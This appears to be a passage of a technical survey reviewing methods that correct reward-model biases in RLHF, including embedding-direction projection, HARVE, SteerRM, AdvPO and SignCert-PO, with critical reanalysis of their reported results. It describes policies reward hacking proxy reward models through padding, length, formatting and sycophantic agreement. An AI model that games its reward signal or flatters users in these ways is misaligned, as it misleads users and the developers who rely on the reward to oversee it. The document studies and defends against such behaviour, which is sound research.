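To find a direction for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues contrasted answers that agree with a user's suggestion with answers that disagree. Projecting out this direction often removed useful agreement. On BigBench, Skywork-Qwen 8B followed wrong suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after it. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it also followed correct suggestions less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%). On maths questions, the correction made the Ai2 model follow more wrong suggestions (88.7%, up from 75.6%) and far fewer correct ones (27.6%, down from 96.3%).

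A separate test by Fein and colleagues suggests why. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to tell two groups of responses apart, removed the direction it used, and trained another. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For long and short answers in the Ai2 model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.509, so one direction held nearly all the information about length that a linear classifier could use. For sycophancy, the classifier had to tell agreement with a correct claim from agreement with an incorrect one, and the AUC before any direction was removed was only 0.49 to 0.77 across the five models. If the embedding barely separates the two kinds of agreement, a linear correction can't reduce the reward for one without affecting the other.

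The reward models also favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.37 between the smallest Skywork model's rewards and resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fein and colleagues argue that a linear correction cannot fix this bias, but they do not report trying one. In their classifier test, removing one direction cut the AUC for style from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, close to the 0.52–0.56 that remained for hedging. Length bias, which they class as simple, still had an AUC of 0.77 in the smallest Skywork model. The division between biases that a linear correction can fix and those it cannot is therefore less clear than their classification suggests.

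### HARVE on eight reward models

Accuracy on RewardHackBench is the percentage of pairs in which the gold answer scores higher. The target categories are the ones HARVE's directions came from, and they differ between reward models. The fine-tuned column gives the better of two versions.

| Reward model | Target, original | Target, fine-tuned | Target, HARVE | Other categories, HARVE change | RM-Bench Hard, HARVE change |
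|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 0.6B | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | +4.4 | +5.1 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | +1.2 | −0.1 |
| GRM-Llama 3B | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | −0.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama 3B | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | +4.2 | +20.7 |
| FsfairX-Llama 8B | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | +0.9 | +3.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | −1.6 | +6.5 |
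| InternLM2 20B | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | −1.9 | +1.1 |
| Mean | 62.3 | 69.6 | 86.2 | +1.0 | +5.3 |

Liu and colleagues' averages for HARVE do not match these model-by-model scores. They report a mean gain of 21.1 points on the target categories and a lead of 13.7 over fine-tuning, but the scores give 24.0 and 16.6. For RM-Bench Hard, they report a gain of 2.4 points, but the scores give 5.3. They also write that accuracy on the other categories rose for all eight models, but it fell for three. The target categories improved substantially in every model, whichever averages are right.

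The RM-Bench result is weaker evidence. Nearly half of the gain comes from RM-Mistral, and the other seven models gained an average of 3.1 points. Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench scores when choosing each model's correction strength, so the benchmark is not an independent test. The averages also include some losses. GRM-Llama's accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on hard chat pairs but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths.

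The edit raised average accuracy across the eight models from 77% to 90% on the sycophantic group (reasoning slanted towards the user, disclaimers in place of an answer, missing caveats), from 79% to 89% on broken legal reasoning, and from 75% to 84% on false or empty displays of authority. The gain on off-topic answers was smaller, from 67% to 73%, and accuracy on fluent answers with errors fell slightly, from 80% to 79%. Liu and colleagues took no directions from these last two groups.

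A difference between the tests could explain why the result for sycophancy seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' failure to correct it. In RewardHackBench, the answer that leans towards the user is always the worse one, so a correction that also lowered the reward for correct agreement, as Fein and colleagues' did, would still score well.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Of the three teams, only HARVE's compared its correction with fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training data mixed the same 157 RewardHackBench pairs with three or five times as many general preference pairs. Fine-tuning did better than HARVE on the categories HARVE did not target, with an average gain of 2.2 points for the five-to-one mixture.

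HARVE's large lead on the target categories may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the method. The baseline was fine-tuned at a low learning rate for three passes over at most 942 pairs, in batches of 16. That is fewer than 180 updates, and several models hardly changed. Liu and colleagues tuned the strength of HARVE's edit for each model but used one set of fine-tuning settings for all of them. They also kept the reward head frozen during fine-tuning, so the baseline couldn't adjust the one vector that HARVE edits. A closer comparison would refit only the head on the same pairs, much as deep feature reweighting does for image classifiers. This would show whether HARVE's choice of directions improves on ordinary training of the last layer.

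### Does hacking occupy several dimensions?

Liu and colleagues conclude, mainly from an ablation, that reward hacking occupies several dimensions of the embedding space. They computed a style direction by comparing the embeddings of the longest and shortest quarters of the gold answers in untargeted categories. They then split each hacking direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder at right angles to it. Removing the style direction lowered accuracy on the target categories by 0.8 points on average, removing the remainders raised it by 5.3, and removing the full hacking directions raised it by 16.7. Because the gain from removing the full directions far exceeds the combined effect of the other two removals, they infer that hacking arises from directions that interact.

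With a linear head, directions can't interact in this way. On the fooled pairs that define a hacking direction, removing the whole direction lowers the hacked answers' average lead by exactly the sum of the reductions from removing its two parts separately. Gains in accuracy need not add up, because accuracy changes only when a pair's order changes. Suppose a hacked answer leads by 0.9 points, removing the style part takes away 0.4, and removing the remainder takes away 0.6. The gold answer moves ahead only when both parts are removed.

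The ablation shows that a single style direction cannot account for the failures, since removing it didn't help on average. But the ablation splits each category's direction in two and does not test whether the categories share one direction. Directions estimated from a few pairs would differ even if the underlying flaw were the same, and HARVE keeps every direction that isn't nearly a combination of the others. A more direct test of the claim would compare the full edit with an edit along a single direction averaged over all the fooled pairs.

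The original models' uneven failures are better evidence. GRM-Llama preferred the gold answer in 99% of pairs where the hacked answer fell back on disclaimers, but in only 21% of those where it dropped a caveat. When the hacked answer invented sources, the smallest Skywork model preferred the gold answer in 34% of pairs, and the largest InternLM2 model did so in 98%. A developer who estimates a direction from one kind of fault therefore has little reason to expect it to fix the others.

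### Markdown and the claim of entanglement

With SteerRM, the six Llama-based reward models gained 9.2, 7.4, 7.3, 3.4, 6.3 and 10.3 points of accuracy on hard RM-Bench pairs, which matches the reported average of 7.3. Because accuracy fell on the other pairs, overall accuracy rose by only about half a point. One of the six is a Skywork reward model and two others are derived from Skywork reward models, so the results are not fully independent. Sun and colleagues also tested a 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model, which gained 5.7 points on hard pairs and lost 4.3 on easy ones.

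The correction left most of the style bias in place. A reward model that ignored style would be about equally accurate on easy and hard pairs, but the average accuracy gap between them fell only from 41.9 points to 29.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from aspects of style other than Markdown, such as length. Zeroing more features narrowed the gap further in the Skywork model, whose overall accuracy peaked with 30 features zeroed.

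Some of the supporting tests provide weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues suggest. In Skywork, the gain on hard pairs was 1.4 points when they used 100 example pairs and 9.2 when they used the default of 500, although they write that the results are comparable. In a test with polite phrases added to wrong answers, SteerRM raised accuracy from 61% to 66%, a difference of ten pairs out of 200. Features that they chose on Skywork also affected other models, but did not always improve them. The accuracy of Tulu, a reward model from Ai2, rose from 33.9% to 62.3% on hard pairs, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% on easy pairs and from 73.8% to 63.4% on pairs with matching formats. Tulu also had a slight bias towards plain answers afterwards, which suggests an overcorrection.

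Sun and colleagues also found formatting features mostly in layers 1 to 3 and concluded that the model encodes the bias early. They searched only the first ten of 32 layers, so they could not have found such features in later layers.

SteerRM justifies using sparse autoencoders by the failure of a simpler method, subtracting the average Markdown difference from the hidden states. It attributes the failure to entanglement. Skywork's accuracy on safety pairs, where formatting matters little, fell from 96.5% to 50.1%, which supports that explanation. But the simpler method also subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones with no formatting to remove, while zeroing a Markdown feature has little effect on a response where that feature is already inactive. Subtracting the vector from plain responses could produce hidden states unlike those the model normally sees, and this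 could ruin accuracy even if the average direction contained only formatting.

Projecting out the average direction at the same layers would help separate these explanations, because the size of the edit would then depend on the response. Another useful control would be to rebuild the hidden states without zeroing any features. In the layers that SteerRM edits, rebuilding alone changed the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 points on average, so the main results combine the effect of the zeroed features with the effect of errors in rebuilding.

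### From benchmark pairs to a policy

None of the three teams trained a policy against the corrected reward. The only evidence for HARVE and SteerRM is accuracy on fixed pairs. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to choose among responses, which applies some optimisation pressure but leaves the language model unchanged.

A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked one. For open-ended prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, Fein and colleagues estimated a new length direction from the two longest and two shortest answers to each of 293 prompts. On 512 other prompts, projection reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. In an automatic comparison that adjusts for length, the corrected choices had win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected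 choices for four reward models, but only 46.2% for the Ai2 model.

On maths problems, where correctness is easier to check, the mean accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four models changed by more than 0.2 points, so removing their remaining length bias made no practical difference to accuracy.

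Best-of-n selection and GRPO both compare responses to the same prompt, so the length bias that matters for them is the bias within a prompt. In the same experiment, an earlier calibration method, which models how reward depends on length across all prompts, cut the overall correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.12, slightly worse than with no correction, so a developer who checked only the overall correlation would have thought the bias was gone.

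A policy in training can also respond to the correction by changing what it writes. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this with a length penalty in GRPO. The policy wrote shorter responses, as intended, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

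## How can a correction be computed while the policy trains?

A direction estimated from example pairs corrects only the flaws that somebody has already noticed, and a policy may find others during training. Two methods need no examples of flaws because they work from the policy's latest responses. AdvPO scores responses with the reward head least favourable to the current policy, chosen from all heads within a certain range of the original. SignCert-PO keeps the original head and calculates how far it would have to change to reverse the sign of each response's advantage. It then gives less weight in training, or even negative weight, to responses for which a small change is enough.

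### Which weights the preference data determines

AdvPO starts from the data that trained the reward model. Zhang and colleagues run both responses of every preference pair through the frozen network and combine the embeddings into a matrix:

M = λI + Σ e eᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ is a positive number that ensures M has an inverse. For any direction p of length 1, pᵀMp equals λ plus the sum of (p · e)² over the training responses. This value is large if many responses had a sizeable component along p, and close to λ if hardly any did.

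The uncertainty of a new response's reward is then

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where b sets the overall level of caution. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the first coordinate measures content and the second measures padding. Suppose that M = diag(100, 1), so the training responses covered content much better than padding, and that b = 1. The sound, plain response A = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1. For the weak, padded response B = (0.4, 1.4), it is about 1.4.

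This formula comes from a confidence region for the head, the set of all w′ that satisfy

(w′ − w)ᵀM(w′ − w) ≤ b²

With the original head w = (1, 0.5), the region is a narrow ellipse. The weight on content can range only from 0.9 to 1.1, but the weight on padding can range from −0.5 to 1.5. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, U is the most that any head in the region can change the response's reward. Calculating U takes little compute, because a developer inverts M only once and each U then takes about d² multiplications for an embedding of d numbers.

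### The least favourable head

AdvPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, picks one head for the whole policy. It looks for the head in the confidence region that minimizes the policy's expected lead in reward over a set of acceptable reference responses. Under a head w′, this lead is w′ · g, where g is the mean embedding of the policy's responses minus the mean embedding of the references. Zhang and colleagues prove that subtracting U from each response's reward is at least as pessimistic as this approach.

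Write the new head as w − v. The task is to maximise v · g subject to vᵀMv ≤ b². With a Lagrange multiplier μ for the constraint, the function to maximise is

v · g − (μ/2)(vᵀMv − b²)

Setting its derivative with respect to v to zero gives g = μMv, so v = M⁻¹g/μ. The best v uses up the whole allowance, which means vᵀMv = b² and therefore μ = √(gᵀM⁻¹g)/b. The correction vector is

v = bM⁻¹g / √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

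and it lowers the policy's expected lead by v · g = b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

In the example, let g = (0.3, 0.4), so the policy's answers have better content than the references but also more padding. The calculation goes as follows:

- M⁻¹g = (0.003, 0.4)
- gᵀM⁻¹g = 0.0009 + 0.16 = 0.1609, whose square root is about 0.401
- v ≈ (0.007, 0.997)
- w − v ≈ (0.993, −0.497)

B's reward drops from 1.1 to −0.30, while A's hardly changes. The policy's expected lead falls from 0.50 to 0.10. Nearly all of the correction falls on padding because M⁻¹ multiplies the content coordinate by 1/100 and the padding coordinate by 1. AdvPO does not require anyone to identify padding as a flaw beforehand.

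The new head is almost the same as the one from projecting out padding at a strength of 2, and it has the same drawback. The score of the long but useful response C = (0.8, 1.0) drops from 1.3 to 0.30, well below A's.

### Why the correction moves

AdvPO trains the policy to maximise the worst-case lead, w · g − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g), with the usual KL penalty. Each response gets the reward (w − v) · e. The policy update can treat v as a constant because w − v minimises the lead within the region, so a small change in v along the region's edge has no first-order effect on the lead. When the policy changes, g changes, and so does v.

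| Policy minus references, g | Head, w − v | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4), more padding than the references | (0.993, −0.497) | 0.99 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.3, 0), the same amount | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| (0.3, −0.4), less padding | (0.993, 1.497) | 0.99 | 2.49 | 2.29 |

If the policy cuts its padding to the level of the references, the penalty disappears and padding again adds half a point per unit. If it cuts further, the reward per unit of padding becomes three times as large as in the original reward model. AdvPO therefore discourages the policy from departing from the references in either direction along coordinates that the training data covered poorly, rather than penalizing padding itself. With a lead of 0.3 in content, the weight on padding reaches zero once the policy's padding exceeds that of the references by about 0.017, so in this example very little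 extra padding is enough to remove the reward for it.

The size of the correction does not depend on how far the policy is from the references, because doubling or halving g leaves v unchanged. A policy very close to its references therefore still gets a full-strength correction. Noise could then have a large effect on the correction's direction, because the mean embeddings are estimated from samples.

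Subtracting v · e also shrinks the rewards, which slows learning much as a lower learning rate would. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues multiply the corrected rewards by a factor that restores their original average size.

### What the reference responses do

For a given head, the average reward of the references is a constant, so subtracting it doesn't change which policy is best. The references matter because they change g, which changes the choice of head.

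Suppose the reference embeddings average (0.5, 0.5) and the policy's embeddings average (0.8, 0.5). Subtracting the reference mean gives g = (0.3, 0), and padding keeps its weight of 0.5. Without references, g is the policy's mean embedding, (0.8, 0.5), and the head becomes about (0.984, −0.487). AdvPO would then penalise padding even though the policy uses no more of it than the acceptable reference answers do.

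Any acceptable answers can serve as references, including responses from the SFT model. In their gold-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response to each prompt in the dataset. They show that the references steer the policy in a useful direction if the average true reward of the references is positive. This condition is hard to check because preference comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, not which reward counts as zero.

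### What the infinite-width assumption means

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the true reward differs from the reward model's score by at most U plus a constant. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network. As a network gets wider, training moves each parameter less from its starting value, and in the limit the network behaves like a linear approximation around that starting point. The true reward is then w* · e for some ideal head w*, plus a bounded remainder. The proof also requires, roughly, that no training example is redundant. Formally, the neural tangent kernel, the matrix that measures how similar the training examples are under this approximation, must be positive definite.

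Under these assumptions, AdvPO corrects only error in the head. Any error in the embedding goes into the constant, which AdvPO ignores. Actual reward models have a finite width and training usually changes the whole network, so the constant could be large and vary between responses. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing earlier work that successfully used a similar one to analyse how language models change during fine-tuning.

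The theorem doesn't provide a usable value for b either. Zhang and colleagues tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and chose the value that kept uncertainty stable late in training and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. This gives a plausible range of heads, but nobody knows how likely that range is to contain the right one.

There is another problem with M, which would remain even in an infinitely wide network. M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, but the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two embeddings in a pair. If both responses in every pair were equally padded, the comparisons would contain no information about how to weight padding. M would still have a large entry for padding, and AdvPO would treat its weight as well established. Ono and colleagues, who developed SignCert-PO, describe a Bayesian alternative that avoids this. With u for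 the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, its matrix is

H = λI + Σ σ(w · u)(1 − σ(w · u)) u uᵀ

When the two responses in each pair are equally padded, the padding entry of H is just λ, so the weight on padding stays uncertain. The paper includes this version for comparison and does not test it.

### How well AdvPO worked

Zhang and colleagues used two datasets: Anthropic HH, which contains conversations with an assistant, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. In their first experiment, they used gold models with 13 billion parameters to label the preference pairs, then flipped 30% of the labels at random. The policy and the proxy reward model each had 7 billion parameters. To provoke reward hacking, they trained the policy for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty.

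Under ordinary PPO, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward eventually fell. AdvPO kept the policy closer to the SFT model, and the gold reward stayed high. The uncertainty U also tended to grow as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the NeurIPS 2024 version of the paper, reports that U correlated with this gap about as strongly as the uncertainty from an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. The correlation was much weaker for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, and it was negative on TL;DR.

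The second experiment used human preferences. Judges compared AdvPO's responses with those of other methods on 200 HH prompts and 100 TL;DR prompts. GPT-4 evaluated each pair twice, with the order swapped, and three people voted whenever it returned a tie or its two verdicts disagreed. The remaining percentages in the table are ties.

| AdvPO against | HH, wins / losses (%) | TL;DR, wins / losses (%) |
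|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| PPO with a penalty on each response's own U | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |
| Ensemble of three 3B reward models | 43.0 / 30.5 | 77 / 20 |
| The same ensemble with reference responses | 38.0 / 21.5 | 76 / 19 |
| Ensemble of three 7B reward models | 29.3 / 21.9 | 60 / 33 |
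| Ensemble of five LoRA reward models | 65.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 16 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but some of its lead may come from using reference responses rather than from pessimism. On TL;DR, it led PPO by 57 points but led a version of PPO that also used reference responses by only 16. The full method also beat AdvPO without references by 57 points. With 100 prompts, the 95% margin of error on a 16-point lead is roughly 19 points, so that lead could be due to chance. On HH, AdvPO led PPO with references by 10.5 points, about the same as the margin of error for that lead.

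It is odd that references help PPO so much, because in theory, subtracting a reference's score from the reward for the same prompt only changes the baseline. That might make training less noisy, but it shouldn't change the best policy. References made no visible difference to the ensemble of 3B models on TL;DR.

The choice of checkpoints also favoured AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest reward on validation prompts. This part of the study had no gold model, so they must have used the proxy reward, which reward hacking inflates. For AdvPO, they chose a checkpoint with a high reward whose uncertainty was not still rising. Applying the same rule to PPO would show how much of AdvPO's lead comes from stopping at a better time.

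The penalty on each response's own U is a useful comparison because it keeps the uncertainty estimate but drops the common direction. It beat plain PPO by 6.5 points on HH and 20 on TL;DR, and AdvPO beat it by 11.5 points on HH and 37 on TL;DR. But AdvPO also used the reference responses, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of choosing one head for the whole policy.

Training took about two days on eight A100 GPUs, after roughly a day of training the reward model. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to the last layer as a limitation, and they did not test models of around 70 billion parameters.

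### How easily does each advantage change sign?

AdvPO needs the preference data to build M, but that data is often unavailable. SignCert-PO needs only the head and the embeddings of the policy's current responses, which the reward model computes anyway.

With ē again for the group's mean embedding, a response's advantage is A = w · (e − ē). If the head changes by δ, the advantage becomes

A + δ · (e − ē)

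A change of a given length has the largest effect when it is parallel to e − ē. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero therefore has length

Δ = |A| / |e − ē|

Ono and colleagues call Δ the certified sign-preservation radius. If the head moves by less than Δ, whatever the direction, training still pushes the response's probability the same way. Δ is small when the response scores close to the group average or when its embedding is far from the others.

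They then suppose that the head could be wrong by up to ε and give each response its worst-case advantage. This reduces the advantage's size by ε|e − ē|, which is the same as multiplying A by

1 − ε/Δ

Suppose a response has an advantage of 0.2 and ε = 0.05. If its embedding is at a distance of 2 from the group mean, Δ = 0.1 and the weight is 0.5, so training still reinforces the response, but half as strongly. At a distance of 5, Δ = 0.04 and the weight is −0.25. The weighted advantage is then −0.05, so training makes the response slightly less likely.

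The reverse happens for low-scoring responses. An advantage of −0.2 at a distance of 5 becomes +0.05, so training reinforces a response that the reward model rated below average. SignCert-PO therefore doesn't generally favor familiar responses, whereas AdvPO discourages the policy from moving into poorly covered directions.

### Reweighting without a common direction

Each response has its own worst-case head because each has its own e − ē. The three responses in the running example, where ε = 0.1, show that a single edited head generally can't reproduce the result.

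| Response | Advantage | Distance from the mean | Δ | Weight | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound and plain | −0.133 | 0.84 | 0.158 | 0.37 | −0.049 |
| B, weak and padded | −0.033 | 0.69 | 0.049 | −1.06 | +0.035 |
| C, long and useful | +0.167 | 0.21 | 0.791 | 0.87 | +0.146 |

With any single head, the advantages in a group add up to zero. These add up to 0.13, so no single head could have produced them. Ono and colleagues chose separate heads partly because one worst-case head for the whole policy would add the same penalty direction to every update, whether or not a response's score is reliable.

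In this example, the reweighting makes matters worse. B's advantage was correct but the easiest to reverse, so SignCert-PO reverses it and training now reinforces the padded answer, while A remains suppressed. The method relies on small changes to the head tending to flip advantages that are wrong, which does not hold here.

SignCert-PO doesn't need the training data, so it allows the head to be wrong by the same amount in every direction. It uses a circle, whereas AdvPO uses an ellipse that is wide only where data is scarce. SignCert-PO therefore can't take into account that the training data determined one weight well and another badly.

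Ono and colleagues set ε separately for each batch so that a chosen fraction q of the responses have Δ below ε. Those responses all get negative weights. They don't clip negative weights to zero or rescale the weights within a group. At q = 0.4, training therefore reverses the advantages of about 40% of responses, however accurate the reward model is.

The guarantee also covers only changes to the head. If all of the reward model's parameters could change, a change of the same size or smaller would flip the sign, at least to a first approximation. To test whether Δ was still informative, Ono and colleagues added random noise to the whole network and counted how often each advantage kept its sign. This count had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Δ. Advantages with a larger Δ also agreed more often with the gold model, which is more directly relevant to reward hacking.

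### SignCert-PO against AdvPO, ensembles and BSPO

The main experiments used the gold-model design. The policies and proxy reward models were Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The tasks were TL;DR and AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. The gold judge was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. All methods sampled eight responses per prompt. The baseline was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation.

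Besides AdvPO, the comparison included an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a penalty for disagreement between them, from *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023). It also included BSPO, from *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). BSPO keeps the policy close to the kinds of response the original policy could have produced. The table shows how often the gold judge preferred the trained policy's response to the dataset's reference response.

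| Win rate (%) | TL;DR, Pythia 1B | TL;DR, Qwen 1.5B | TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | TL;DR, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
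| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest score in five of the six columns. Its lead over AdvPO was 13 points with Pythia 1B and nearly as large on AlpacaFarm with Qwen 1.5B. With the larger models, the lead was 1 to 3 points, which is within the variation between random seeds, and two of the three AdvPO scores for those models come from a single run. In the sixth column, TL;DR with Qwen 1.5B, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr.GRPO, and BSPO beat it by 12 points.

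The ensemble did worse than Dr.GRPO in four of the six settings, which is surprising because Coste and colleagues found that their ensembles always reduced overoptimisation under PPO. With Pythia 1B, the ensemble also did worse than the SFT model. Using three reward models of the full 1-billion-parameter size didn't help, and the win rate was 5.9%.

Ono and colleagues found no public code for AdvPO or BSPO, so they wrote their own versions. They describe AdvPO as adding an uncertainty penalty to the reward but don't mention its reference responses, which made a large difference in Zhang and colleagues' tests. If their version had none, the comparison understates how well AdvPO can perform. They also tuned every method using the gold judge's win rates on the evaluation prompts, trying six values of q for SignCert-PO, four of b² for AdvPO and three of the main threshold for BSPO. All of these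 scores are therefore probably somewhat optimistic, and SignCert-PO had the most settings to choose from.

Two other judges ranked the Pythia 1B policies in the same order. Gemma-3-27B, which is unrelated to the other models, gave win rates of 43.7% for SignCert-PO, 25.1% for AdvPO and 13.3% for Dr.GRPO. This agreement makes it less likely that SignCert-PO merely exploited quirks of the Skywork model.

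SignCert-PO added almost no running time. On eight GPUs, a training step with Pythia 1B took 7.5 seconds for both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO, 9.9 for BSPO and 10.9 for AdvPO. With Qwen 1.5B, AdvPO was 53% slower than Dr.GRPO. AdvPO's formula needs little arithmetic, so a more efficient implementation might close much of this gap. The ensemble was as fast as Dr.GRPO but has to keep several reward models in memory.

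### How much the collapse of the baseline matters

SignCert-PO's 39-point gain over Dr.GRPO with Pythia 1B mostly reflects Dr.GRPO's collapse by the end of training. Dr.GRPO's win rate peaked at 55.8% earlier in the run, while SignCert-PO's peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would leave it about six points below SignCert-PO's best, but a developer would need a reliable judge to know when to stop.

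Ono and colleagues also combined SignCert-PO with the corrected reward model of Ackermann and colleagues. With that reward model, Dr.GRPO scored 57.6% and SignCert-PO scored 62.3%, each from one seed. Reweighting the responses may improve on retraining the reward model alone, but the combination's gain over SignCert-PO alone is too small to be conclusive.

SignCert-PO kept the policy in a region where the proxy reward model was more reliable. On Pythia 1B, the proxy's agreement with the gold model on pairs of the policy's responses stayed around 60% under SignCert-PO, but fell towards 50%, the same as guessing, under Dr.GRPO. The share of advantages with the wrong sign was also lower under SignCert-PO throughout training.

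However, most of the gain doesn't depend on the embeddings. In an ablation, Ono and colleagues replaced Δ with |A| divided by the length of the head, which is the same for every response. This version subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch, and it reached 54.3%. Using each embedding's distance from the mean, as the full method does, added about six points. Consistent with this, the responses with the lowest weights had small advantages, but their distances from the mean were similar to those of other responses.

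This differs from the mechanism in the toy problem that Ono and colleagues use to introduce the method. There, the policy chooses among eight fixed actions. The two that exploit the reward model have large advantages, but SignCert-PO suppresses them because their embeddings are unusually distant. In the language-model experiments, SignCert-PO mainly weakened or reversed weak signals.

### When SignCert-PO fails

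The best value of q depends heavily on the model. These are the win rates on TL;DR with the smallest preference dataset:

| Share of responses reversed, q | 0 (Dr.GRPO) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 21.0 | 20.3 | 30.1 | 49.8 | 60.0 | 53.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 66.9 | 66.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 | 60.1 | 53.6 |

The setting that rescued Pythia lowered Qwen's result by almost seven points. For both models, reversing more responses generally kept the proxy reward model more accurate, so a developer can't choose q by accuracy alone. Ono and colleagues chose it using the gold judge. In ordinary training, a developer would have to use human evaluations or a stronger model instead.

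Training the reward models on more preference data gave mixed results. With ten times as many pairs for Pythia's reward model, SignCert-PO's best setting scored 78%, compared with 55% for Dr.GRPO. With twenty times as many, the reward model had overfitted, and even SignCert-PO's best setting scored eight points below Dr.GRPO's 64%. With more data for Qwen's reward model, both methods scored around 95%. Each result comes from a single run.

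SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With Pythia 1B and a penalty coefficient of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both Dr.GRPO and SignCert-PO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO. Its win rate varied fairly little with the number of responses per prompt, at 54.7% with 4 responses, 60.0% with 8 and 57.4% with 16.

Ono and colleagues acknowledge that SignCert-PO targets only the signs of advantages. By their account, it does not target large errors in individual scores, which can shift the group mean and so flip the signs of other responses' advantages.

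### Other ways to change the reward during training

Some later methods also respond to the policy as it trains, or anticipate what it will exploit, but unlike AdvPO, they don't compute a common direction for the final embedding. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) introduces R2M, which makes repeated, lightweight updates to the reward model using the policy's hidden states. The paper argues that if the reward model is left unchanged, the policy can keep exploiting the same weaknesses throughout training.

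*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) moves the adversarial step before reinforcement learning. It trains the reward model against a simulated policy, which samples several responses and selects among them by reward. It then optimises the real policy on the resulting pessimistic reward. The paper argues that training a policy and a reward model against each other makes convergence harder, because the reward model changes during training. AdvPO's head also changes with the policy, though the confidence region limits how far it can move.

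*Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a more local approach. It changes the reward only in regions where outside evidence indicates a correction is needed, much as some model-editing methods apply a fix to inputs that resemble a stored example. Such a patch can lower the reward for one kind of padded answer without changing the reward for useful long answers in other regions, which no single change to the head can guarantee.

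## Can new feedback teach the correction as the policy changes?

AdvPO and SignCert-PO estimate which rewards are unreliable, but neither uses new human preferences on the policy's latest responses. A developer who can collect some of these preferences could use them to correct the reward directly. The simplest way is to refit the reward head and leave the embeddings unchanged.

### Fitting a change to the head

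Let u be the change in the head, so the new head is w + u. For each new pair i, let dᵢ be the embedding of the response that the annotator chose minus the embedding of the one they rejected. With n pairs, the developer looks for the u that minimises

L(u) = −(1/n) Σ log σ((w + u) · dᵢ) + (λ/2)|u|²

The sum is the usual reward-model loss, and the last term keeps the new head close to the old one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses nearly the same loss in its theory of linear rewards, but penalises the size of the whole head. With little data, that penalty pulls the head towards zero, whereas a penalty on u pulls it towards the original reward model.

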